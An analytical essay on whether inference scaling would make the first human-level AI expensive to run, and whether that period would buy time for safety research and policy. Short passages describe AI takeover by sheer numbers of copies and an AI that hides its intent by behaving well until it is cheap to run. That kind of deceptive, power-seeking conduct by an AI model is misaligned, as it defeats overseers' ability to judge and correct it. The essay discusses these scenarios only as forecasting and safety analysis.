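# An expensive first human-level AI as a window for safety research and governance

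## What it means for human-level AI to arrive expensive

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do the cognitive work of a human professional, such as an accountant or a programmer. Several companies are trying to build it. A good deal of thinking in AI safety and governance concerns the months just after one of them succeeds, when the cost of running the new system will matter.

Suppose a laboratory has a system that can do a software engineer's job. An engineer costs $800 a day, and the system costs $20,000 for the same work. The laboratory can afford to run some copies, show them to ministers and lend them to safety researchers, but few employers would replace a department with them. If the system cost $20 a day, the laboratory would immediately want to run as many copies as its chips could hold. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), a technical report for the think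 tank GovAI, Toby Ord argues that a change in how developers improve their models makes the expensive case more likely than it used to look. He first made this argument that February, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*.

### Training compute, inference compute and tokens

AI developers pay for computing power, or compute, at two stages. Training compute is used to make a model. Chips run for months to adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and the developer pays for this once, however many people later use the model. Inference compute is used to run the trained model, and its cost recurs with every use. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky (2022) compared these two costs to those of Windows, which was expensive for Microsoft to develop but costs a person at home very little to run.

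Language models read and write text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, and developers usually charge by the token. Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models of late 2026, lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

For years developers improved their models mainly by raising training compute, which fitted the Windows picture well. Then in September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and published a chart showing that its score on a hard mathematics test rose with the compute spent on each question. This approach, called inference scaling, gets expensive quickly. Ryan Kidd (2025), in *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, notes that o1's accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the compute, so each further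 gain of the same size multiplies the cost by the same factor.

Ord cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that using ten times the inference compute on a task can help as much as using three to ten times the compute in the main stage of training, though the gains often level off after a few factors of ten. Within that range, a developer who cannot yet train a model good enough for the engineer's job might still get there by running a weaker one for much longer, which would make the first system to do the job very expensive to run.

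Developers can also use inference compute before they release a product. They run an expensive model on many problems, keep the good answers, and use them as training data. Training a cheaper model to reproduce a more expensive model's outputs is called distillation. When it works, the developer pays the high cost once, and users may never have to pay it.

### How the costs multiply

A system can be expensive to run because each token is expensive to produce. Producing one token takes roughly two arithmetic operations for each parameter in use, so a model that uses ten times as many parameters needs about ten times the computation per token. Faster output also costs more. Anthropic charges double for a mode of Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times as fast.

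A system can also be costly because it uses a great many tokens. It may produce a very long chain of reasoning, or make many attempts in parallel and keep the best, or split a project among many instances that check one another. For a given piece of work,

cost = price per token × tokens per attempt × number of attempts.

The table applies this to one day of the engineer's work. Only the $40 is a real price; the other figures are illustrative, and the calculation leaves out input tokens. The last column gives the cost ratio, which is the AI's cost to complete a task divided by a human's cost to complete the same task.

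| System | Price per million output tokens | Output tokens for the day's work | Cost | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $40 | 5 million | $200 | 0.25 |
| Larger model | $400 | 5 million | $2,000 | 2.5 |
| Longer reasoning or more attempts | $40 | 50 million | $2,000 | 2.5 |
| Both | $400 | 50 million | $20,000 | 25 |

Either change alone makes the system somewhat more expensive than the engineer, at a price some employers might pay. Together they raise the cost to $20,000 a day. Reductions multiply in the same way, so a developer who halves both the token price and the number of tokens cuts the bill to a quarter.

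Real projects have already gone far past the bottom row. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of how a group of AI agents resolved a famous open question about the equations of fluid motion, using about 130 billion output tokens over about 88 hours. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the unreleased model costs to run, but at the public price of the company's GPT-6 Astra, $50 per million tokens, the output would cost $6.5 million, or about $74,000 an hour.

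A large AI bill doesn't necessarily mean a high cost ratio. Sheryl Estrada (2026), in *McKinsey: Cheaper AI models, bigger AI bills*, reports that companies' spending on AI has risen even as the price of a token has fallen. Part of such a rise can come from giving the AI longer projects, which a human would also have charged more for, and that part doesn't change the ratio. The ratio rises only when the AI needs more compute for the same work. Determining whether AI costs more than a person therefore requires comparing their costs on the same task, since token prices and total bills are not enough.

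A copy here means however much of a model must be running to do the work of one human professional. If the engineer's job takes ten parallel attempts, those ten together count as one copy. If each piece of work takes a hundred times as much compute, a fixed stock of chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. Ord notes that one could equally picture the same number of systems working a hundred times more slowly, because the work done per day is the same.

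### One task, one job or every job

Writers use "human-level AI" in at least three senses, and the start of the expensive period differs by years depending on which one is meant.

On the loosest definition, AI is human-level once it matches people at a single task. By that definition, expensive human-level AI has already arrived for some tasks. OpenAI's o3, announced in December 2024, scored 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The average worker from Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid jobs, scores 75%. Kidd estimates that o3 cost around $3,000 a puzzle at its most powerful setting, far more than a person would cost. Its success had little effect on employment because nobody solves ARC-AGI puzzles for a living.

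Ord grants that AI is much better than people at some tasks and much worse at others, which makes a single "human level" hard to locate. He suggests asking of a particular job whether the first systems to do it better than humans cost more or less than the wage. A job includes many tasks, so when AI can do the whole job depends on the hardest of them. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scores 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark made up of freelance projects, up from 17.9% for the previous version. These scores suggest that AI's abilities are still uneven, with some whole projects within its reach but most still beyond it.

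The strictest definition of human-level AI covers every job. Karnofsky had in mind a system able to do anything a human could do while working remotely from a computer. Tom Davidson's *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can "readily" perform 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that a business could profitably put the AI to work on a task with less than a year of engineering. A system that cost 25 times the engineer's wage would ordinarily fail that test, however able it was. AGI in Davidson's sense therefore cannot arrive expensive. The expensive period comes before it, so a forecast of when AGI will arrive is closer to a forecast of when that period ends.

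These dates could be far apart. In 2023 Davidson put about 40% on a gap of more than five years between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily do all of them. On the one-job reading, the period might open and close for translators long before it opened for trial lawyers. On the every-job reading, it would open last, and quite possibly in a world where cheap AI already did most work. Expensive human-level AI would change less in that world, and there would be less quiet time to study it.

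### What opens the period and what ends it

The expensive period is the time between the first human-level AI and when it becomes cheap enough to deploy widely. It begins when a system can do the work but costs more than a human would. Outsiders may not notice that it has begun. Ord points out that a developer who uses inference compute in training could make its best models considerably more capable without anyone outside the company knowing.

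The window may also never open. If the first human-level system owes its ability mostly to training, it could be cheap to run from the start. The developer could also move to mass deployment almost at once if there is a hardware overhang, meaning that far more computing power exists than is needed to run the first human-level AI.

The most obvious way for the period to end is for the cost to fall. Chips improve, engineers get the same answers from fewer tokens, and distillation moves the ability into a smaller model. In June 2026, Anthropic offered two new models at less than half the token price of their predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. If the cost drops while large numbers of chips are available to run the system, the result is a deployment overhang, meaning unused capacity that lets the number of running copies jump.

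New data centres can end the period even if each copy still needs as much compute as before. They let the developer run more copies, and a larger supply of chips may lower the price of renting them.

Some buyers will not wait for either. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents Than It’d Cost Them* (Frank Landymore, 2026) quotes Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, as saying that for his team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees". His team still has its employees, so this is not a case of AI replacing people at a loss. An employer might accept a high cost ratio for work that must be finished overnight, or for work that no available person can do. The fluid-motion result is an example, since no one could have been paid to produce it in 88 hours. With enough such buyers, a system can spread while it still costs more than human labour.

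A rival may undercut the first developer. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model r1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI announced o1. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, replying to Kidd, put r1's price at about a twentieth of o1's. A laboratory that had planned a slow and careful introduction would have to reconsider it if a rival undercut its price like this, even if its own costs had not fallen.

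The last possibility is that the model's weights, the parameters needed to run it, are stolen or openly released. This matters less for an expensive model than for a cheap one. Ord observes that a thief who gets the weights for nothing still has to pay for inference, which is most of the expense. Kidd adds that a smaller model with a high running cost is easier to steal but hard to do much with unless the thief is very rich. Both arguments apply to use at scale. Someone who wants help with a few dangerous tasks, such as obtaining a chemical or biological weapon, may be able to afford even $20,000 a day. Theft or release also takes the decision about deployment away from the developer and lets other people start work on cutting the cost.

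### Three expectations

Researchers disagree about how useful such a period would be. Ord thinks an expensive start could leave human-level systems available for safety research and for demonstrations to policymakers before they transform society. It could also slow takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, because fewer copies would be working to improve AI. Others expect the period to be too short to matter, or not to happen at all. In Karnofsky's 2022 calculation, training a system takes so much more computing power than running it that the developer could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Still others expect the period to be wasted. Gwern wrote, in a comment that Willison (2025) reposted, that much of the point of a model like o1 is to produce training data for the next model. A developer who agrees has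 reason to keep an expensive system in-house and use the period to make a cheaper and stronger one.

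## The view that an expensive start buys time

Toby Ord bases his hope for a useful expensive period on how much more a system costs to run when its developer reaches a given ability by inference scaling instead of training. In an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Ord supposed that AI would transform society once it was two generations beyond GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Each generation had taken about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before. If a developer reached that level by training, the system might cost $1 an hour to run. Ord estimated that reaching it by inference scaling instead would make every use cost 10,000 times as much.

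If the system cost $1 an hour, companies would immediately try to move all kinds of jobs onto it. At $10,000 an hour, Ord said, it "might not affect things very much at all at first", and he hopes researchers and policymakers could use that delay.

### Where the factor of 10,000 comes from

An appendix to Ord's GovAI report gives a rough formula for the compute that a model uses over its lifetime:

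C ≈ ND + C<sub>post</sub> + dNI

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, d the number of tasks the model performs and I the number of tokens it produces per task. The middle term covers the later stages of training. Developers who want ten times the training compute usually multiply N and D by about 3.2 each. N also appears in the last term, so each use of the bigger model costs about 3.2 times as much. Raising I tenfold makes each use cost ten times as much but doesn't change the training cost.

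The two tenfold increases don't produce the same improvement. Epoch AI gives a range of three to ten, and *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* uses about five as a rule of thumb. The table applies three, five and ten to a developer that wants the benefit of 10,000 times the training compute, assuming that the fully trained model would cost $1 an hour.

| Training compute that tenfold inference replaces | Inference increase needed | Running cost relative to the trained model | Cost per hour |
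|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10,000 times | 100 times | $100 |
| 5 times | about 500,000 times | about 5,000 times | about $5,000 |
| about 3 times | 100 million times | 1 million times | $1 million |

Ord's $10,000 is close to the middle row. But the top row's $100 an hour is what an engineer on $800 a day costs, so that row has hardly any expensive period. The bottom row is probably out of reach, because most techniques stop helping long before a 100-million-fold increase. Ord also warns that developers can't simply have a model reason for longer, because it loses coherence unless they train it not to.

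Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, checked whether developers were taking this route. He compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model from early 2025, with the earlier model he assumes Anthropic built it from. Anthropic had improved the newer model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Ord estimated how much better the newer model would score than the older one at the same number of tokens, credited that part of the gain to training, and credited the rest to longer reasoning. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the score rose by 34 percentage points, 28 of them from reasoning up to 30 times as long. Longer reasoning accounted for 63% of the gain on a science test and 92% on a mock olympiad qualifying exam. Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, concluded that more of AI's future progress would come from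 inference scaling, and that this would make progress slower.

Ord's comparison covers one pair of models from one company, and it is nearly two years old. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* also objects to how people use the term "inference scaling". On its definition, a gain comes from inference scaling only if the cost ratio has risen, so extra tokens spent on longer projects don't count. This objection doesn't apply to Ord's comparison, since both models answered the same questions. But the comparison is still little evidence about whether AI will cost more than people, because thirty times a few cents is less than a mathematician charges.

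Ord has since stressed that the argument is conditional. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he expects developers to split their compute between the main stage of training, reinforcement learning and inference, perhaps in the ratio 3:1:2. He expects big consequences for governance if inference becomes the main thing that developers scale, but he doesn't predict that it will.

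### Showing the system to people in power

Ord's example of a demonstration is a six-hour session before the United Nations General Assembly. Even at $1 million an hour, it would cost $6 million, which a large AI company or government could easily pay. Delegates could question the system themselves and see what was coming. Ord thinks the range of policies the public will accept is harder to shift when nobody outside a company can try its best models.

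How much warning this gives depends on how fast the price then falls. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord for 80,000 Hours, suggested a fall of somewhat less than tenfold a year. If the price fell a full tenfold each year, a system that costs $10,000 an hour today would cost $10 an hour in three years. Ord expects new groups of users to arrive as the price drops below $5,000, then $2,000, then $1,000. Those early customers might teach policymakers more than a staged session could, since they would choose their own tasks and could report the failures.

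Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) had already made a similar argument about the cost of training in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They argue that the developers who spend most will usually discover dangerous capabilities first, which gives governments a "critical period" before others can reproduce them. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls this gap an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Her examples of how to use it include stockpiling protective equipment, screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping operators of critical infrastructure rework their security. Most of this can be done without access to the model, but officials have to believe the forecast, and a demonstration could help convince them.

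Toner cautions that the buffer is often only a couple of years and could be too short for the work. She also limits the argument to misuse by people, because societies have long experience of adapting to the misuse of powerful tools but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

### Studying the real system

Safety researchers currently have to work on weaker models and hope that their results carry over. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects a "safety windfall" once the real system exists, because researchers can then probe it under controlled conditions and use its own abilities to speed up their work. In his model, safety progress is very rapid for some weeks or months, stays fast for about another year, and then returns to roughly its earlier rate. These durations are assumptions, but if they are roughly right, even a short expensive period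 would be valuable, and one lasting about a year would capture most of the windfall.

Bostrom has a deliberate pause in mind, though, and a delay caused by high running costs is less useful to researchers. Part of his windfall comes from using the system to work on safety, which a high price restricts. Experiments also become expensive. If a failure shows up once in 10,000 tasks, and each task takes an hour at $10,000 an hour, finding one example would cost about $100 million. Researchers could still examine the model's internals or test the situations that worry them most, but they couldn't observe its ordinary behaviour at anything like the scale of later use.

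The cheap system that eventually reaches the public may also be a different model. If the developer cuts the cost by distillation, the smaller model could behave differently from the one researchers studied. Wiblin raised a related worry about complacency, because the further ahead people try to look by spending more, the more likely AI designs are to have changed by the time the price comes down.

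In *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, Ryan Kidd suggests that these systems would be easier to study because they do more of their work in written reasoning, which people can read and monitor as long as developers keep that reasoning in language. He is less sure about studying the model's internals. A smaller model that runs for longer has fewer parameters, but it may pack the same concepts into them more densely.

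Kidd originally expected reinforcement learning on written reasoning to be fairly safe too, because he thought it would reward good steps as well as correct final answers. After a comment from the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, he withdrew this and wrote that more such training would be bad for safety. The correction doesn't affect his argument about cost, but it means the training that lets a model reason at such length could also make it more dangerous. Researchers might need some of the extra time to deal with that danger.

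### Few copies, and what they could still do

In Karnofsky's scenario, several hundred million human-level AIs overwhelm humanity through their numbers, speed and coordination. In January 2025, Kidd thought leading models would cost about a thousand times more to deploy than people had expected. He wrote that this threat "seems much less plausible" if the first human-level systems cost as much to run as OpenAI's o3 at its most powerful setting.

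Cutting several hundred million copies by a factor of a thousand leaves several hundred thousand. Ord starts from a lower figure, the "millions" of copies that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects a developer to be able to run. If each copy needed a hundred times as much inference compute, the developer could run only tens of thousands. Either number is too small to replace a national workforce or to defeat humanity by headcount, but it would still be an enormous research staff if the developer put every copy to work on AI.

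If the extra inference slows the copies down instead, they could lose their speed advantage. Amodei estimates that AI systems work at 10 to 100 times human speed, so a hundredfold slowdown would bring them to between a tenth of human speed and human speed. The same increase in inference can't have both effects in full, so anyone adding up the safety benefits should count it only once.

Wiblin drew the most reassuring conclusion, that an early superhuman AI that wanted to take over would not find enough compute in the world to run the copies it needed, and would probably realise this. But an AI that realised this would have a reason to behave well until it became cheap to run, so its good behaviour before then would be weaker evidence that it was safe.

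The number of copies also matters less if each copy thinks much better than any person. Kidd uses Bostrom's distinction between speed superintelligence, which thinks faster than people; collective superintelligence, which combines many minds; and qualitative superintelligence, which thinks better. He worries somewhat less about the first two and slightly more about the third, at least for the first generation of systems. Inference scaling uses compute to deepen each answer, and a few very deep answers might be enough to design a weapon or plan a seizure of power.

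High costs also determine who gets those answers. Ord is most concerned about use outside the open market. A company might use a million times the usual amount of inference on its own most important problems, or its government might want the same ability. For a while, a small group could have advice that nobody else could match. This is a serious drawback of the expensive period, and the people best able to shorten or extend that period might be the ones who benefit from it.

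### Profits that would otherwise buy more copies

Profits from a cheap human-level system could fund its expansion. If a copy does an engineer's $800 of daily work for $20, the developer could make up to $780 a day from it, enough to run another 39 copies. The developer could keep reinvesting the profits in more copies as long as there are customers and spare chips. If a copy instead costs $20,000 a day to run, each one that competes with the engineer loses $19,200 a day, leaving no profit from that work to fund expansion.

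But some customers would pay more than an engineer's wage. Ord points out that the developer's revenue depends on how many customers remain when the price goes up tenfold. Revenue falls if fewer than a tenth remain, but it doubles if a fifth remain, and the developer can then buy more chips even though most employers can't afford its product.

Investors can also supply the money before there are any profits. OpenAI has published graphs in which its compute and its revenue both roughly triple each year, and it argues that more compute brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute. In Tremlett and Ord, Ord doubts that compute drives revenue and thinks it more likely that growing revenue determines how much compute OpenAI can afford. On his view, a loss-making system would do little to finance its own spread. Investors who expected the cost to fall might still pay for the chips in advance,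 and the developer would have plenty of capacity ready when the cost fell.

### Stolen weights and a few dangerous answers

Ord's February essay concluded that protecting the weights would matter less because a thief would still have to pay for inference. By October, Ord had softened the claim to "somewhat" and added a warning about misuse. Kidd writes that a terrorist group would struggle to pay for much output. A state could pay, but a rival state with more chips and electricity could get more out of the same model. A smaller model would also be easier to steal under a proposed limit on how much data can leave the building where a company stores its weights.

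A high price protects least against someone who needs only a few answers. Ord roughly estimates that an ordinary answer takes 1,000 tokens, and he imagines someone using 100,000 times the usual inference on a handful of important tasks, or 100 million tokens per answer. At the $40 per million that Anthropic charges for Fable 5.2's output, each answer would cost $4,000. Someone planning an attack could afford several. They also might not need to steal anything, since extra inference could bring a weaker, openly available model up to the necessary level, provided its performance was still improving. Any time gained against this danger has to come from preparations like the ones Toner describes.

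### When the inference goes into training

All of these benefits depend on developers running the extra inference when people use the system. They might run it during training instead. Ord describes how they could do this through repeated rounds of distillation, in which each new model thinks for longer to produce the answers that train the next.

Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved in this way. The program chose its moves by searching through possible continuations, running its neural network thousands of times, and DeepMind trained the network to predict the results of the search. After 36 hours the program had overtaken the version that beat the world champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days it had an estimated rating of 5,185 with search, while the best human players are in the low 3,000s. Without search, the network alone still rated 3,055, about the level of a professional,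 so training had greatly reduced the computation needed for professional-level play.

Ord is unsure that this would work for language models. The gains could run out quickly, or each round could need a larger model. As of October 2025, he had not seen a laboratory do it successfully. It is easier in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, than in most professional work.

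If it does work, the expensive human-level system might exist only inside the laboratory, as a step towards a cheap one. Gwern expected something like this in his reply to Kidd. Outsiders could easily miss it, because an internal project that uses a million times the normal inference needs no more compute than a million ordinary users. Ord therefore wants companies to disclose what their internal models can do. Without disclosure, the first human-level system that governments and outside researchers see could already be cheap enough to deploy everywhere.

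## The view that the expensive period will be too short to matter

Holden Karnofsky expected the first human-level AI to be cheap enough to run in huge numbers from the start, so there would be no expensive period to use. Other writers accept that it may start out expensive but expect that to change within days or months. The system might find ways to run more cheaply, or its developer might buy up most of the world's chips.

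### Hundreds of millions of copies from one training run

Karnofsky's sums are in a footnote to *AI could defeat all of us combined*. He assumed that training the system would take 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations and that running one copy would take 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. He adapted both figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Dividing one by the other gives

10<sup>30</sup> ÷ 10<sup>14</sup> = 10<sup>16</sup> seconds ≈ 300 million years,

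so the computing power that trained the system could run about 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky compared this to 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and he expected the copies to earn money that would pay for more hardware. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, also assumes that the developer would reuse its training resources to run the millions of copies he expects.

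The premise is that training takes several hundred million times as much compute as running one copy for a year. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) points out that the ratio is far smaller for human brains. Raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes only about 20 times the computation of one year of the engineer's work. If AI had the same ratio, the hardware that trained it could run only 20 copies for a year.

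A low ratio doesn't make a system expensive, though. Byrnes also gave a 75% chance that a single high-end gaming PC from January 2023 could run a human-level system, once people had spent a few years making it efficient. Anyone who could afford to train that system could afford many more PCs.

Inference scaling could undermine Karnofsky's conclusion because it can lower training compute while raising running compute. Suppose a developer uses only 10<sup>26</sup> operations for training, a ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's figure, and makes up the difference with inference. The table uses the range of exchange rates that Ord's argument relies on.

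| Case | Training operations | Operations per second for one copy | Copy-years the training compute could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's assumptions | 10<sup>30</sup> | 10<sup>14</sup> | 300 million |
| Tenfold inference replaces 10 times the training | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>16</sup> | 300 |
| Tenfold inference replaces 5 times the training | 10<sup>26</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 6 |
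| Tenfold inference replaces about 3 times the training | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>20</sup> | 0.03 |

The bottom row is probably unachievable, but even the second row eliminates nearly all of Karnofsky's copies. A developer that did the full training run and then increased inference a thousandfold would still have about 300,000 copies. The premise therefore fails when inference replaces much of the training, but it can hold when a large increase in inference is added to full training.

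Developers train with far less compute than Karnofsky assumed. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic has clarified that this figure includes the later stages of training. The largest models may have used more. But low training compute isn't evidence that compute has shifted to inference, because better algorithms can reduce the compute needed both to train a model and to run it. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in ability to algorithms.

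A developer may also have many more chips than the size of its training run suggests. Epoch AI, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), estimates that at the end of 2025 Anthropic had the equivalent of at least a million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. An H100 can do roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at its peak, so a million of them could do 10<sup>26</sup> operations in little more than a day. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* explains that developers also use most of their research compute on experiments and other work outside the final training run. In the table's third row, a developer with a million H100s could run about 2,000 copies at once, while the amount of compute used for training would be enough to run six copies for a year.

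That assumes the developer gives every chip to the new system. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's servers were already failing to keep up with demand, and that paying customers faced usage limits and outages. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* objects to the assumption that a developer would train an AI researcher on a large cluster and then use the same cluster to run millions of instances. To improve the system, the developer would need some of those chips for experiments and training its successor. This hardly matters if each copy needs as little compute as Karnofsky assumed, since a tenth of the chips would still run about a million copies, but a developer that can run only 2,000 copies has to choose between running them, serving customers and training the next model.

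### Savings the system could find for itself

The researcher Nathan Helm-Burger accepts that the first human-level AI may be a wasteful assembly of tricks that uses an enormous amount of inference compute, but he expects most of the waste to disappear within hours or days, too soon for the expensive stage to matter to a forecast. He argues that a system that needs many times more computation than a human brain must still have easy efficiency gains available, and that a human-level system could find them without help.

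One critic replied that a developer would gain something like one extra Einstein, who might speed up existing AI laboratories by a factor of 1.2. The gains would compound, but perhaps slowly and smoothly.

Helm-Burger answered that some discoveries take much longer to use than others. A new learning algorithm takes a long time to help because the developer has to retrain the model, but a better way of organising the model's work, such as splitting up tasks differently or making fewer attempts, needs no retraining. The system could test such ideas quickly and cheaply, so he expects large improvements within days.

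The critic wasn't convinced, because the field already has Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who can make both sorts of discovery, and his work hasn't produced obvious jumps within days. The critic allowed that such jumps might be happening, with companies' release schedules hiding their timing.

Some evidence suggests that costs could fall quickly. Before releasing each new model, Anthropic gives it code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an average speedup of about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. If a human-level system costing $20,000 a day could cut its own running cost by a factor of 52, it would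 cost less than $400 a day, half the engineer's wage.

However, it would be surprising if savings that large were still available, because developers already use models to look for them. A company with a $20,000-a-day system would have good reason to have its engineers and previous models look for savings first, so much of the waste that is easy to remove might be gone before the system reached human level. Improvements that work on a small model can also fail on a large one. Anthropic describes a project in which AI agents looked for ways to have a weak model supervise a stronger one. The agents recovered 97% of the possible improvement, against about 23% for two human researchers, but the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

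The length of the expensive period also depends on the source of the cost. In the earlier example, the system costs $20,000 a day because it uses a larger model and more tokens, each of which raises the cost tenfold. If it could do the same work with a tenth of the tokens, without retraining, it would still cost $2,000 a day, two and a half times the engineer's wage. To get below $800, the developer would probably also need a smaller or more efficient model, and training one could take weeks or months.

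Some of the extra tokens may be necessary. If the system reaches human level only because it reasons for longer, cutting its reasoning will make it worse at the job. Helm-Burger's comparison with the brain suggests that a much cheaper system is possible, but it doesn't show that anyone could find one in a few days.

Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research fit the critic's view better, at least up to early 2026. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering at the leading laboratories about 1.6 times as fast, but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of research, and faster engineers still have to wait for experiments that need compute. These figures describe systems below human level, so they can't rule out a sudden change at that threshold.

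Later evidence exists, but most of it isn't public. The evaluation group METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Even people who had seen that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. If a model did find a very large saving in a week, outsiders might learn of it only when the price changed.

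### Outbidding every other buyer

Byrnes also argues that a company whose AI could replace a highly skilled person in any remote job, including founding a company, would end up running copies of it on most of the world's AI hardware. The company could earn more from a rented chip than anyone using the chip for something else, so it could outbid them and then use the profits to rent more chips. If two companies had such systems, they would bid against each other, and the chips would run human-level AI whoever won.

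This reasoning depends on the cost ratio. If chips are nearly all of a system's cost, the most its developer can pay for them without losing money is

highest affordable price = current market price ÷ cost ratio.

If a system does the engineer's $800 of work for $200, its cost ratio is 0.25, and its developer could pay up to four times the market price for chips. If the system costs $20,000 a day, the ratio is 25, and the developer would break even only if chips cost a twenty-fifth of their current price. In that case, outbidding other chip buyers can't end the expensive period by itself, although customers who will pay far more than a wage could get the bidding started. Heavy bidding also raises chip prices, which pushes a developer's cost ratio back up towards 1.

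Byrnes had reason to expect a low ratio, since he thought a gaming PC would probably be enough for human-level AI. But that estimate was for a system that people had already spent years improving, and he expected human-level AI to come from something other than a language model. In his 2023 post, he rejected the idea that the first system would barely fit on the world's largest cluster. He wrote that researchers do far more experiments on small clusters than on large ones, so a start-up or university group might find the crucial algorithm and get it working on its existing hardware. The large, heavily funded language models of 2026 look less like a small group's discovery.

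Critics of the outbidding argument also doubted that the outbidding would happen quickly. Cloud companies have contracts with other customers and can't hand over all their chips at once. The new system's customers have to decide to pay for it, and many will take time to reorganise their work. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky, questions whether people would know how to manage hundreds of millions of new workers who arrived within about a year, or have a use for them outside certain sectors.

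The AI companies of 2026 offer a partial test. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the five best-resourced developers had used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together had used about 15–20%. Anthropic's annualised revenue then rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in three months. It agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, from its competitor xAI, as part of a deal worth up to $15 billion a year. The hourly price of AI chips rose by about 30%, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic and OpenAI were most likely the cause.

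A company with fast-growing revenue can buy computing capacity even from a direct rival, but taking over most of the world's supply takes longer. In an illustration from Epoch AI, two companies together start with 20% of the world's AI compute, and their combined share grows by a third each year. They reach 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. A company whose AI could do any remote job could bid much more, so it might move faster.

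Long contracts can help the bidder as well as hold it back. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes Anthropic's five-year lease of more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips. The initial lease at one of the data centres that house them runs for ten years. Other companies can't easily take that capacity while Anthropic keeps paying. But the chips arrive in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, so even a signed contract doesn't provide all of them immediately.

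Slow adoption by customers may be less of an obstacle, because lenders will pay for chips before the revenue exists. Investors lent nearly $50 billion for a building programme that Anthropic had announced when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. A developer with a convincing human-level system could probably borrow much more, and could use some copies of the system to run its own businesses.

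A government that built the system, or took control of it, might also refuse to run it on servers it didn't own, for fear of theft. Byrnes agreed that a government or a cautious company might do this, but he expected it to delay the spread by only a few months, since the model could leak or a less careful rival could build its own. A ban on training more powerful systems might not help either, because developers could still run the one they had.

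### What would have to be true about cost and speed

Karnofsky's argument holds only if the first human-level system gets most of its ability from training and costs less to run than a human worker's wage. Its developer could then deploy it widely without waiting for running costs to fall. The argument doesn't apply to a system that initially costs $20,000 a day to run.

Helm-Burger's view is right only if that $20,000 falls by a factor of more than 25 within days, almost entirely through changes that require no retraining. If even the last factor of two or three requires a new model, the expensive period lasts at least until the developer has trained it.

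Byrnes's argument depends on the system already being cheaper than the people it replaces, by enough to stay profitable as chip prices rise, and on cloud companies moving their chips to the highest bidder within months. If Helm-Burger is right about the savings, systems could become that cheap very soon after the first one appears, and the main delay would then be the wait for chips.

A delay of several months might still be useful. Bostrom expects an early burst of safety progress, and researchers would miss nearly all of it if the cost collapsed within days. If a developer spent six months waiting for chips, they could have time for much of it.

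## The view that the time will be wasted

Gwern and Steven Byrnes both doubt that six months with an expensive system would do much good. The time would help safety researchers only if the developer let them use the system, and Gwern expects the developer to keep it to itself and spend the time making it cheap. Byrnes expects plenty of activity but doesn't think any of it will change what happens next.

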